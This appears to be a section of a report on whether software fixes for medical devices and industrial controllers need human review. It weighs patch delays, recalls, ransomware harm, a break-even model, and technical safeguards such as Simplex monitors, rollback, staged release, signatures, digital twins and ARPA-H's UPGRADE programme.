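Plant operators can also recognise physically impossible readings. If a tank appears to empty in an instant while its outlet valve is closed, the sensor or its data link has probably failed. Software can apply the same test only if an engineer thought to include it.

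Manufacturers have little reason to publicise faulty changes that their engineers catch before release, so the clearest example comes from ordinary computers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a recent update of XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems, and found that somebody had hidden a back door in it. Linux distributors withdrew the update before it reached most of their stable releases.

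The attacker had become one of the project's maintainers, so the normal release process offered little protection. Freund was measuring something else, not reviewing the update, when he saw a number that looked wrong and investigated it. The case shows how valuable a curious expert can be, but a manufacturer cannot count on one noticing the next bad update.

### Conditions for effective review

Reviewers do better when they have evidence that did not come from the author of the change. Showing programmers what each patch did when it ran raised their success rate from 20 out of 28 to 28 out of 28. The equivalent for a device would be recordings from a test pump before and after the patch, including its dose, timing and alarms.

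A warning can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which had serious errors deliberately added in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice based on the judgements of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could disappear if all the models made the same mistake.

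Warnings may make reviewers too suspicious, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong advice, some dismissed alerts, and some lost trust in an AI after seeing it make errors. If a trial reports only how many bad proposals people caught, general distrust could look like good judgement.

Reviewers should form their own view before they see the machine's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found in a randomised experiment that trainee teachers were less influenced by bad advice when they did this. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which found that people became much worse at matching faces when an AI was wrong, also cites early evidence for deciding first. This is only a partial remedy, since the doctors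 in Chanda's study answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. An engineer could diagnose the fault from the device's logs before opening the proposed patch.

The mammogram results suggest that competence matters, and reviewers need to be competent in what they are reviewing. An engineer who knows the pump's software may not know what a two-minute pause does to a patient on a particular drug. Reviewers also need few enough decisions that they can consider each one carefully.

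Evidence is mixed on whether more time helps reviewers. Reviewers in Khojah's study spent longer on the labelled code but did not examine it more thoroughly. A longer deadline may therefore help little unless the engineer uses it to run tests, some of which take hours and cannot be run in a review of a few minutes.

None of these experiments tested reviewers' authority to refuse, because participants could reject a patch or a diagnosis without consequences for themselves. An engineer who wants to refuse a patch may face pressure from a hospital waiting for its pumps and a manager asking for a release date. If the engineer can't refuse under that pressure, the review won't stop any bad patches, even when it finds the defects.

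## What does waiting for human review cost, and when is it worth it?

A device stays faulty while someone reviews the fix. The delay does almost no harm if the fault rarely matters, but a great deal if the fault is stopping a patient's insulin. Medical devices often wait months or years for an update, but most of the delays hospitals describe have little to do with reviewing the change.

### Two statistics and their origins

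Arguments for faster patching often rely on the statistics that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply a critical update and that 53% of hospital equipment has critical vulnerabilities. Hodson (2026) repeats both in a trade-press article about a government research contract with Siemens Healthineers.

For the 491-day average, Hodson cites *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay Miles Brundage wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Brundage gives no method for the number. It probably comes from slides the essay links to, which ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, used in 2024 to present a patching programme to possible contractors. Neither Hodson nor Brundage explains which hospitals and updates the average covers, or whether the count starts when a weakness becomes public or when a patch is ready. It is safer to use the vaguer claim on the programme's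 own page, ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, that health technology "can take over a year to patch at scale".

The 53% figure is easier to trace. Hahn (2022), in *Cynerio Research Finds Critical Medical Device Risks Continue to Threaten Hospital Security*, announced it on behalf of Cynerio, a company that sells security products to hospitals. Cynerio had monitored the network traffic of more than 10 million devices, some of them not medical, at over 300 of its customers' hospitals and other sites worldwide. Later accounts omit these details. Brundage's essay applies the figure to medical equipment at American hospitals, and Hodson's article applies it to all hospital equipment. 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, credits the figure to the FBI, which had quoted it from an outside report in a 2022 warning.

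Attackers never use many of the vulnerabilities that researchers find. Claroty's *State of CPS Security Healthcare 2023* (2023), from another security company, found that 23% of medical devices had at least one weakness that attackers were known to have exploited somewhere. The figure does not show whether an attacker could reach the weakness on a particular ward, or whether a patch for the device existed.

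### Where the time goes

*Patching Up* (Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how patches reach devices. It draws on 23 interviews with staff at nine healthcare organisations and three device manufacturers, and on details of how 25 particular devices received updates. The table sorts the delays that the interviewees described.

| Cause of delay | Example | Would ending human review shorten it? |
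|---|---|---|
| Finding out about an update | One hospital had about 400 suppliers, and staff could not check every supplier's website each month | No |
| Judging it | Staff read release notes and discussed changed screens with users | Yes |
| Paying for it | A technician described a €10,000 bill for a Windows update that office staff simply download | No |
| Reaching the device | Technicians took six months to update 200 machines that record heart rhythms | No |
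| Taking it out of use | Technicians went from department to department to arrange 15 minutes of downtime | No |
| Having no patch | The device's operating system no longer received security fixes | No |

Hospitals did little technical review and usually left testing to the manufacturer or supplier, though some suppliers would not provide release notes. Review is slower at the manufacturer, which has to show that the device still works safely after each change. *Software Patches for Medical Devices*, by the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, warns that patches not validated in this way can make devices faulty or inoperative. To save money, manufacturers often validate several changes together and release them every three or six months, so a finished security fix may wait for an unrelated feature.

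Some hospital staff also delay updates on purpose because they would rather not disturb a working device, and they have some reason for caution. One technician estimated that about 5% of updates caused a problem that required a rollback, and hospitals had rolled back updates on four of the 25 devices in the study. At another hospital, a user accepted an update that appeared on a device's screen. The update took several hours, and the hospital lost half a day of appointments.

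The interviews don't show how many days each cause adds. But if review took five days of a 491-day wait, abolishing it would still leave 486. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes a programme that aims to secure hospital equipment "in days instead of months". Much of the programme's work concerns delays other than review. Siemens Healthineers, for example, plans to simulate patients' visits and staff schedules to find the least disruptive time for each update.

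Industrial plants also wait to install patches, often until a planned shutdown. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017) examined more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a vulnerability's disclosure. The figure is old, and plants that leave their controllers visible on the internet may also be careless about patching.

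Delays can also build up before a plant hears of a fix. Agarwal, in *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, describes two 2026 cases involving software used in critical infrastructure. The developers began fixing the code within a day of receiving the reports, but the public advisories came seven and 11 weeks later. One project never issued a numbered release containing the fix. An AI system that wrote the patch in an hour would have saved less than a day in either case.

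### Heart pumps that missed their updates

An Impella is a small pump on a catheter that supports a patient's heart, and a bedside controller runs it. In April 2026 the manufacturer, Abiomed, told US hospitals that some controllers lacked four hardware changes. According to the FDA's *Heart Pump Correction*, the changes included keeping a video cable away from a chip that its static electricity could disrupt, and replacing a circuit board whose faults could stop the pump. A controller without these changes might fail to start or suddenly stop the pump's support, and staff would have to find another controller. Abiomed had reported no serious injuries or deaths from these problems by 14 April.

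Abiomed already had all four remedies. According to the FDA's recall database, it applied them only when a controller came in for servicing, so controllers that never came in did not get them. A review of old servicing records revealed this. MedTech Dive reports that Johnson & Johnson audited Abiomed's quality system after buying the company and regards the resulting recalls as evidence that its processes work.

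The audits kept finding problems. Recall Atlas' *Abiomed, Inc. recalls Automated Impella Controller* (2026) lists a Class I recall dated 4 November for controllers that lacked hardware changes and firmware or software updates. In an entry from September, Abiomed reported faults it had patched seven years earlier, in 2019, including one that affected the accuracy of a pressure signal.

The changes were already reaching other controllers, so faster approval would not have helped the ones that missed them. As with the Luna breathing machines, someone had to check which units had missed the correction.

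### Harm from attacks on unpatched systems

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread between Windows computers around the world and locked their files. Trend Micro's *Securing Connected Hospitals* recounts that British hospitals lost access to patient records, diverted ambulances and cancelled scans and operations. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts. Officials estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

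Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack, and most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that it covered. The hospitals could have tested the patch for a month and still installed it in time, so setting a deadline for installation mattered more than skipping the tests.

Later studies have tried to measure how such attacks affect patients. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, cites a study in which 44.4% of ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations disrupted care. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) studied older Americans already in hospital when ransomware struck. About 4 in 100 died in hospital, compared with about 3 in 100 in normal times. McGlave and colleagues estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 of these patients from 2016 to 2021.

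Late device updates probably account for only a small part of those ransomware deaths. Attackers also get in with stolen passwords and deceptive emails. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that hospital incident data do not show device vulnerabilities to be common routes of attack. But Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* reports that 41% of respondents to a 2026 survey had suffered a network intrusion that required them to isolate devices. Both findings can be true, since an attacker who enters through an office computer can still reach a scanner. Patching the scanner might limit the damage without preventing the break-in.

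### How soon attackers arrive

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 432 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2025. For 32% of them, the evidence dated from the day the vulnerability became public or earlier, so a hospital could have been attacked even if it installed every patch immediately.

A researcher told Axios in July 2026 that one attacker had produced a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026). The experts Axios interviewed expect AI to help defenders in the long run but attackers first, leaving a gap of two to three years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026),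 although it believes good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

Most devices need fixes less urgently than these figures suggest. VulnCheck's list contains only exploited flaws, and most published flaws never appear on such a list. An attacker can target a hospital's web server from another continent, but has to be near a pacemaker to attack it. A delay for review that is harmless for some devices can therefore be reckless for others.

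### A break-even delay

In a simple model, let p be the chance that an update is harmful and B the harm it does if so. The expected harm of installing it without review is p × B. If reviewers catch a fraction c of harmful updates, review reduces the expected harm by c × p × B.

Review also leaves the old fault in place for longer. Let r be the chance each day that the unfixed fault causes harm, E the size of that harm and D the number of days that review adds. The delay costs about r × D × E, so review lowers expected harm when:

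c × p × B > r × D × E

Dividing both sides by r × E gives the longest delay that is worth accepting:

break-even delay = (c × p × B) ÷ (r × E)

Comparing the harm that review prevents with the harm that delay causes requires a common scale. In a hypothetical case, a hospital considering a security update for its infusion pumps counts an unnecessary clinic visit as 1 point and more serious injuries in proportion. If 2% of updates are harmful, a harmful update does 50 points of damage per pump, and reviewers would catch 60% of harmful updates, then review prevents an average of 0.6 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.6 points of harm per pump. Each day, the unfixed weakness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 200 points of harm per pump, an average of 0.02 points a day, so review is worth a delay of up to 30 days.

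| Case | c | B | r per day | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.6 | 50 | 0.0001 | 30 days |
| Attack ten times as likely | 0.6 | 50 | 0.001 | 3 days |
| Harm from a bad update cut to a tenth | 0.6 | 5 | 0.0001 | 3 days |
| Reviewers catch few bad updates | 0.1 | 50 | 0.0001 | 5 days |
| Pump already failing | 0.6 | 50 | 0.05 | 86 minutes |

In every row, p is 0.02 and E is 200. In the last row, the fault has a 5% chance of hurting the patient each day, so even a competent review has to finish within an hour and a half. A manufacturer can rarely guarantee a review that fast at night, which is a good reason to approve resets and other fixed-menu repairs in advance.

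D includes only the days that review adds. If a pump can't leave the ward for another month, an engineer can examine the patch during that month without adding to D. A hospital underestimates D if it counts the hours an engineer spends reading the patch but not the three weeks the patch spent in a queue.

The model also suggests which updates to review first, but few hospitals have the information to use it that way. BetaNews' *Hospitals struggle with visibility of connected medical devices* describes a survey of hospital security chiefs by the company Asimily. Only 22% set priorities by how a device was used and how critical it was, and 15% had no clear process.

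### The 2017 pacemaker update

Waiting for a person made sense for Abbott's pacemaker firmware, even though that person could not inspect the code. In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that attackers could interfere with heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017. The pacemaker firmware arrived a year after those claims, and patients then had to wait for their next clinic visit to get it.

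Clinics supervised the update because it could fail while the patient depended on the device. Besides the 0.003% of pacemakers that might lose all function, experience with earlier firmware suggested that 0.161% would fail to complete the update and reload the old version, and 0.023% would lose their programmed settings. The FDA estimated that about 465,000 pacemakers in the US were affected. If all had received the update, at these rates roughly 750 would have gone back to the old version, 107 would have lost their settings and 14 would have stopped working.

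A doctor could not lower those numbers by looking at the firmware, so c was close to zero. Supervision reduced B instead, because staff could restore the settings or pace the heart by other means. Suppose a total loss of function does 100 points of harm at home but 10 in a clinic, and a successful attack does 100. If we count only total losses of function, supervision prevents 0.00003 × 90 = 0.0027 points of harm per update. That benefit justifies a six-month wait unless attackers seriously harm more than about 25 of the 465,000 patients a year.

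Abbott knew of no attacks when it released the firmware. Some attacks could have been mistaken for ordinary device failures, but it seems unlikely that 25 a year would have gone unnoticed. Uptake was the arrangement's weaker point, since only about a quarter of active devices had the firmware two years later. If the wait is two years, the threshold falls to about six seriously harmed patients a year. With these invented values, supervision still looks like the right choice, though a patient who does not depend on pacing gains less from it and could reasonably update sooner.

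### What the model leaves out

The inequality leaves out the loss from rejecting good fixes. If reviewers reject a fraction f of good fixes and each rejection adds W days of delay, the expected loss is (1 − p) × f × r × W × E. In the experiment by Papotti and colleagues, students caught 89% of bad fixes but also rejected 76% of good ones. In the infusion pump case, that catch rate alone would justify a delay of about 44 days. If each wrongly rejected fix takes another 30 days to replace, the break-even delay falls to 22 days.

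The daily risk also changes over time. It can jump when a vulnerability becomes public, and again when the manufacturer releases the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find out what changed. A week of private review before the release may therefore be much safer than a week of waiting afterwards. The catch rate also depends on how long the review lasts. If an engineer needs four days to run a test on a real pump, a three-day review will end before the test can catch anything.

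An average failure rate doesn't show how many devices fail at once. A ward can replace one failed pump with a spare, but a bad update or an attack might stop 500 pumps in the same hour, which would do far more than 500 times the harm of a single failure. Installing an update on a few devices first limits how many pumps a bad update can stop at once, which makes a long review less necessary.

The largest difficulty is that nobody knows r for most devices. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 a day could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the break-even delay could be anywhere from 3 to 300 days. The model is still useful when the answer is the same across that range, as it is for a pump that has stopped working. When the answer changes, the hospital should look for a way to reduce the risk while it waits.

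### Isolation as a stopgap

Disconnecting a device from the network can provide that extra time. In October 2025, months before the recalls over missing updates, Abiomed warned that attackers could exploit weaknesses in the Impella controller to take control of it or stop the pump. The FDA's *Alert* explains that Abiomed had no patch yet, so it arranged to disable the controllers' network connections while it worked on one and told hospitals to keep the controllers in a secure place. The controllers could keep supporting patients, and nobody had reported an attack or an injury.

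Some old devices need the stopgap permanently. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, concludes that patching probably cannot address their risks sufficiently because the technology is outdated or incompatible. Hospitals in the study by Kustosch and colleagues often put devices on a separate part of the network, a practice called segmentation, instead of patching them regularly. Cynerio, which sells segmentation products, claims that segmentation can address over 90% of the critical risks from connected medical devices.

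If isolation cut r by 90% with no drawbacks, the break-even delay in the infusion pump case would rise from 30 days to 300. But isolation usually has drawbacks. A disconnected pump may not send its readings to the nurses' station, and a technician has to visit it to install the patch. If losing the connection caused 0.01 points of harm a day, the break-even delay would be only 50 days.

Network isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. One badly configured device can expose everything on the same network segment, and earlier studies found printers and smartphones sharing segments with medical equipment. Isolation also doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the device, or against hardware faults such as the loose cable inside an Impella controller.

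### Letting others find the fault

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) studied a similar problem for ordinary computers in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. They compared two risks that change over time. The risk from a bad patch is highest on the day of its release and falls as other users install it, report problems and prompt the vendor to fix them. The risk of a break-in grows as more attackers learn to use the vulnerability. An administrator should install the patch when the two expected costs are equal. They suggested waiting 10 or 30 days, based on data from past patches.

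In their model, waiting is useful even though nobody reviews the update, because information arrives from people who installed it sooner. This works well for office computers, since millions of them may run the same software. The fault in CrowdStrike's update became apparent within minutes, and a hospital that had delayed the update by a day would have been unharmed.

Attackers now move faster than they did in 2002, which favours a shorter wait. Device owners also have fewer other users to learn from. If only 200 hospitals use a particular pump and all of them wait 30 days for others to report problems with a patch, they will learn nothing by waiting. A patch that software has just written for one broken pump has no earlier users, so waiting is useless unless somebody tests the patch in the meantime.

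## Which technical checks can limit the harm of an unreviewed change?

Engineers can limit what an unreviewed change can do, how many devices receive it and how long it stays installed. They can build these checks before they know what the change will be, so the checks can apply even to a patch that software writes overnight for one broken pump.

### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance monitors a device while it works and intervenes before it does something dangerous. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the equipment. The filter's designers can concentrate on safety and leave performance to the main controller, so the filter can stay the same when the main controller's software changes.

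The Simplex architecture is a well-known form of runtime assurance. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version for industrial systems whose software has to change over time. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller, which may be new and unverified, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module checks what the high-performance controller proposes and switches to the simple one when the system nears its limits. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the high-performance one.

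Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because the simple controller must take over while it can still recover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the design to an artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin automatically. The simple controller can only turn the pump off and cannot counteract insulin the patient has already received, so the decision module has to predict danger early enough for turning the pump off to prevent it.

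Suppose a patient's glucose is G, one unit of insulin lowers it by S, the body still has I units to absorb, and the new software proposes a dose of d units. If the patient eats nothing, the module should allow the dose only when:

G − S × (I + d) ≥ 70

Here 70 mg/dL is the lowest acceptable glucose. If G is 150, S is 40 and I is 1, the largest permitted dose is one unit. A simpler module that stopped the pump only when glucose reached 70 would allow five units at 150, and stopping the pump later would not remove the insulin already delivered. Commercial pumps have similar protections. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) imitates them with rules that account for active insulin and block every mealtime dose when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. In the simulation, the rules also make the patient eat 15 grams of carbohydrate. A real pump can only sound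 an alarm, which may not wake a sleeping patient.

This check stops commands outside the limits, whether they come from a bad patch, an attack or a badly trained model. In the *Neural Simplex* simulations, a poorly trained controller working alone reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but it never reached one after retraining on runs in which Simplex protected the patient.

The decision module cannot detect harm that stays within its limits. A patch that gives slightly too little insulin every day would never trigger the switch to the fallback, and neither would an overdose caused by a glucose sensor that reads too high. The new software must also be unable to alter the decision module or freeze the module's processor. The fallback has to suit the patient, which the Safety Mode in Accolade pacemakers did not always do.

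*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using runtime enforcement alongside tests and proofs, because tests and proofs cannot rule out situations that a device's designers did not foresee.

### Two stored versions

A device with enough memory can hold two complete copies of its software. It keeps running the old version while it writes the new one into the other half of its memory, so a power cut during the download does no damage. At the next restart, a small boot program starts the new version on trial. If the new version doesn't confirm within a few minutes that it is working, a watchdog restarts the device and the boot program returns to the old version, even if nobody has noticed the failure. Abbott's pacemakers had a comparable fallback.

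Automatic rollback works well when new software fails to start or soon crashes, but much less well when the software runs smoothly and does the wrong thing. If a patch made a pump skip its dose limit after a battery change, the pump would start normally and pass its trial, and the error might not appear until the battery was changed three weeks later. A longer trial would help only if the device could detect the error when it happened.

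Rolling back an insulin pump's software cannot remove a wrong dose from the patient's body. Injected insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, and the patient may need sugar or emergency treatment, so the device has to alert someone as well as roll back. It must also keep the record of what it delivered, because a pump that restarts from an old checkpoint may repeat a dose. Similarly, if an industrial controller has opened a valve and mixed two chemicals, restoring its software does not separate them.

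### A lock while the device is in use

An in-use lock stops a device from installing an update while it is treating a patient or running a process, but still lets it download the update. This prevents a restart in the middle of an infusion, for example. Stoddard Manikin, the security chief of Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, says in Georgia Tech's *What if Hospitals Could Automatically Protect Patients from Cyber Threats?* that almost any downtime for a reboot "can create chaos in the clinical environment".

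The lock affects only the timing. If the update is defective, it will install safely between patients and harm the next one.

The device also has to detect when it is in use. When a nurse pauses a pump to change a bag, the software registers the pump as idle, although the patient still needs the drug. A safer lock would require a second sign, such as a nurse's confirmation that the tubing is disconnected. Insulin pumps, pacemakers and many chemical processes are rarely idle, so someone has to arrange a substitute or a planned stop before the lock can open.

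A strict lock can also leave the busiest pumps unpatched the longest. A maximum wait solves this if the device alerts a technician when the wait ends, but not if it installs the update anyway. A lock on one device does not cover the computers around it. At the Hatch nuclear plant, a lock on the reactor's control system would not have helped, because the engineer was updating an office computer.

### Staged release and the rule of three

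In a staged release, the manufacturer installs an update on a few devices first and extends it only if they keep working. Even a short first stage would probably have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file. The manufacturer needs to write a stopping rule in advance, such as "stop if any pump gives an unexplained wrong dose, or if restarts are twice as common as on the old version". Without one, staff under pressure to finish can explain away each failure. Devices that stop reporting should count as failures, since the worst updates may leave a device unable to report.

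Rare failures are harder to catch. Let p be the chance that the update causes a failure on any one device, and suppose that failures on different devices are independent. The chance of seeing no failures on n devices is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a run of n good results would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

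p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 devices take an update without a failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to 100 failures if the update then goes to 10,000 patients. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need 30,000 devices without a failure, and many fleets are smaller than that. The recall of Luna G3 breathing machines, for example, covered 20,160. Testing an update on a whole fleet would also expose every patient to any fault before the test was finished.

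The table gives the chance that a first stage of each size contains at least one failure.

| Devices in the first stage | True failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These figures assume that every failure happens during the trial and that someone reports it. If only a share q of failures both happen during the trial and get reported, the upper limit rises to about 3 ÷ (n × q). Suppose half of the failures caused by an update appear within the two-week trial, and users report a fifth of those. Then q is 0.1, and a trial of 300 devices with no reported failures shows only that the rate is probably below 10%. If a fault always takes a month to appear, q is zero, and a two-week trial will miss it however many devices are included. Automatic reports from the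 devices can raise q for crashes and restarts, but they will miss a dose that a pump miscalculates, because the pump will record it as correct.

The first devices to receive a change also have to resemble the rest. Three hundred pumps in one well-run hospital share a network, a set of drugs and a team of technicians, so they are closer to one test than to 300. A manufacturer learns more by spreading the same 300 across many wards and hospitals.

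For a patch written to repair a single device, n is 1. One success gives an upper limit of 95%, which is nearly worthless.

### Signatures from several keys

A digital signature lets a device check where an update came from. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the update file, and the device checks it with a matching public key. If anyone alters the file, the check fails. However, anyone who steals the secret key can sign any file.

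The Update Framework, a design that security researchers published in 2010, divides the signing of updates among several sets of keys. One set signs the list of currently valid keys, and another signs the list of approved files. Two more are used to confirm that the lists belong together and are recent, so an attacker cannot keep a device on a vulnerable version by resending old files. The manufacturer can require several signatures on the most important lists, such as two out of three, and have different people keep those keys offline.

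Uptane, included here for comparison, adapts this design to cars. The manufacturer keeps one repository of signed software, with its main keys offline, and a second that specifies what each car should install. A car accepts an update only if the two agree. An attacker who takes over the second repository can still choose a bad combination of genuine programs, but cannot add a malicious program.

These signatures prove who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it works. Tandem's battery-draining app and Boston Scientific's faulty pacemaker firmware could both have carried valid signatures, because they came from their manufacturers. Requiring several keys adds a check on quality only if the key holders do different work. For example, a testing laboratory could hold one key and use it only after running the update on a real pump. If one automated process holds all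 three keys, an error in that process can put all three signatures on a faulty update.

Signing also complicates other safeguards. Protection against installing old versions can block a legitimate rollback, so the device needs an exception for the version it has just replaced. A device that writes its own patches should not hold a key that can approve them, because malicious software on the device could use it too.

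### Testing on a digital twin

Engineers can test a change on a digital twin, a software replica of the equipment, without risking a patient. Some twins use an emulator, a program that imitates a device's processor so the real firmware can run on an ordinary computer. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) suggests using emulation to reproduce field incidents and assess firmware updates, including for old devices that their designers no longer test.

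A twin can also include the device's surroundings. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small software hospital with patient-record systems, industrial controllers and separate network zones, built partly to evaluate patches. Tests like these can reveal harmful interactions between products. If engineers had run Baxter's pump firmware for several days on a copy of its customers' altered networks, they might have seen the connection errors build up before any infusion stopped.

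The twin needs a simulated patient to test a dose. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) used a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts for pre-clinical testing, with 30 virtual patients. The rule of three does not apply to such tests. Engineers can run 30,000 simulations overnight, but if the model omits blocked tubing, none will reveal that a patch fails to respond to a blockage.

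Twins also go out of date. Rawat and colleagues call their system "emulation-anchored" to make clear that it does not follow a live hospital in real time. If a hospital replaces a server but doesn't update the twin, it will test patches against its old network.

### The UPGRADE programme

The largest attempt to apply these ideas in hospitals is ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme, short for Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense. The agency announced it in May 2024 and planned to invest more than $50 million. According to ARPA-H, the platform would search models of a hospital's systems for weaknesses, obtain or write a fix, test it in the model and install it within days, with as little interruption as possible.

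ARPA-H divides the work into four technical areas:

1. A vulnerability mitigation platform, which hospital staff would use to manage the whole process.
2. Detailed digital twins of hospital equipment.
3. Automatic detection of software vulnerabilities.
4. Automatic development of defences against them.

The programme runs for three years in two phases (ARPA-H, 2024), and teams reach the second only if they perform well enough in the first. The agency has initially committed up to $43 million, shared among ten teams. The amounts that individual teams quote may include later phases, so adding them up is not a reliable way to check that total.

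ARPA-H lists what each team will do. Georgia Tech, Vanderbilt University and Siemens Healthineers are building systems to help hospitals find, plan and install fixes. Northeastern University is making digital twins for a whole hospital system. Hawksbill and HRL are modelling how expert hackers work, to find weaknesses sooner. Red Balloon Security is making the unusual software packages in medical devices easier to analyse. Aarno Labs wants to generate fixes and verify them mathematically. Trail of Bits plans to use AI to create several remedies for each weakness. Galois is looking for defences that use existing settings on devices and networks.

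Northeastern University has a budget of up to $19 million and plans to emulate more than 1,500 pieces of equipment in its first 12 months. Vanderbilt has up to $7 million. Georgia Tech's first phase began in September 2025 with $4.9 million, and GTRI's *Protecting Patients* (2026) reports that the total could reach $12 million over three years. Hodson reports a first-phase budget of $6.9 million for Siemens Healthineers.

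#### What hospital staff would decide

ARPA-H has described the human role in different ways. In its *Module Announcement; Universal PatchinG and Remediation for Autonomous DEfense (UPGRADE)* (2024), it promises protection "without requiring additional personnel or manual effort". But UPGRADE's manager, Andrew Carney, told Hurley (2024), in *A pro explains how to UPGRADE patch management in healthcare*, that "people will be the deciders". Both can be true if software does the searching, writing and testing and leaves staff with a short decision at the end.

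Most of the teams' plans fit that description. *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* describes dashboards on which people give final approval to each remedy. GTRI wants security staff to understand a fix's likely impact before they deploy it. The Siemens Healthineers system would recommend which weaknesses to fix and when, along with changes to staffing and patients' appointments. Galois's software would write instructions for fixing each device, and Galois expects hospital staff to follow them "using their judgment along the way".

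Galois also builds defences that automatically reconfigure the hospital's network to isolate a vulnerable device. Staff may have less say over each of these actions, and an error could cut a pump off from the nurses' station.

Staff will seldom be able to judge the patch itself, even though they are well placed to judge whether a ward can spare its pumps on Tuesday. The patch's safety will therefore depend mostly on the twins and the automatic tests.

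ARPA-H says in its *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* that not every device needs a twin, and that the twins need not reproduce a device's physical behaviour because the programme concentrates on software vulnerabilities, though some may include simulated patients. A pump's twin that leaves out the motor could confirm that a patch closes a security hole but miss that the patch makes the pump deliver late. ARPA-H reduces this risk by favouring patches and settings that manufacturers already supply, and looks to new remedies for the weaknesses that remain. Galois warns that a hospital's own patch might conflict with the manufacturer's next update, so it plans to put a small filtering device in front of the equipment without changing the equipment's software.

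#### Results by late 2026

The published results are early and come from simulations. After the programme's second hackathon, Galois reported that its team had defended against eight of nine vulnerabilities. The organisers based the vulnerabilities on real flaws in medical devices and software, and placed each vulnerable device in a simulated network modelled on a small, medium or large hospital. Eight out of nine is consistent with a true success rate from about 52% to nearly 100%. Galois did not report how often its defences blocked traffic that patients needed, which matters just as much in a hospital.

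In August 2026, GTRI's researchers were testing infusion pumps and still developing their network testbed. They are working with three Georgia health systems that will let them try the platform in different settings. None of the teams' announcements describes an automatically written patch running on a device in clinical use, so UPGRADE does not yet provide a failure rate for unreviewed changes.

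### Why checks can fail together

Several weak checks can combine into a strong one if they miss different errors. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 1,000 harmful changes (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will pass all three. But suppose that 5% of harmful changes rest on a wrong assumption built into all three checks. Each check can still have a 10% miss rate when tested alone, yet at least 5% of harmful changes will pass all three, at least 50 times as many as with independent mistakes.

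Suppose a pump's engineers believe a drug comes in only one concentration, but one ward uses a version five times as strong. A patch calculates the flow from the standard concentration. The digital twin uses the same figure, so the patch passes its test. The signature is valid, the flow stays within the runtime monitor's limit on millilitres per hour, and the pump runs smoothly, so it never rolls back. The patient receives five times the intended dose. A staged release might expose the error, but only if that ward is in the first stage and someone there connects the patient's condition with the pump.

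Automation can spread an assumption from one check to the next. Vanderbilt plans to have language models build emulators from user manuals and public code. This could produce twins of many devices quickly. But a patch-writing model that learned from the same manual would repeat the manual's errors, and its patches would pass tests on the twin despite them. The twin could also miss bugs that no manual would describe, such as the one in Baxter's log memory.

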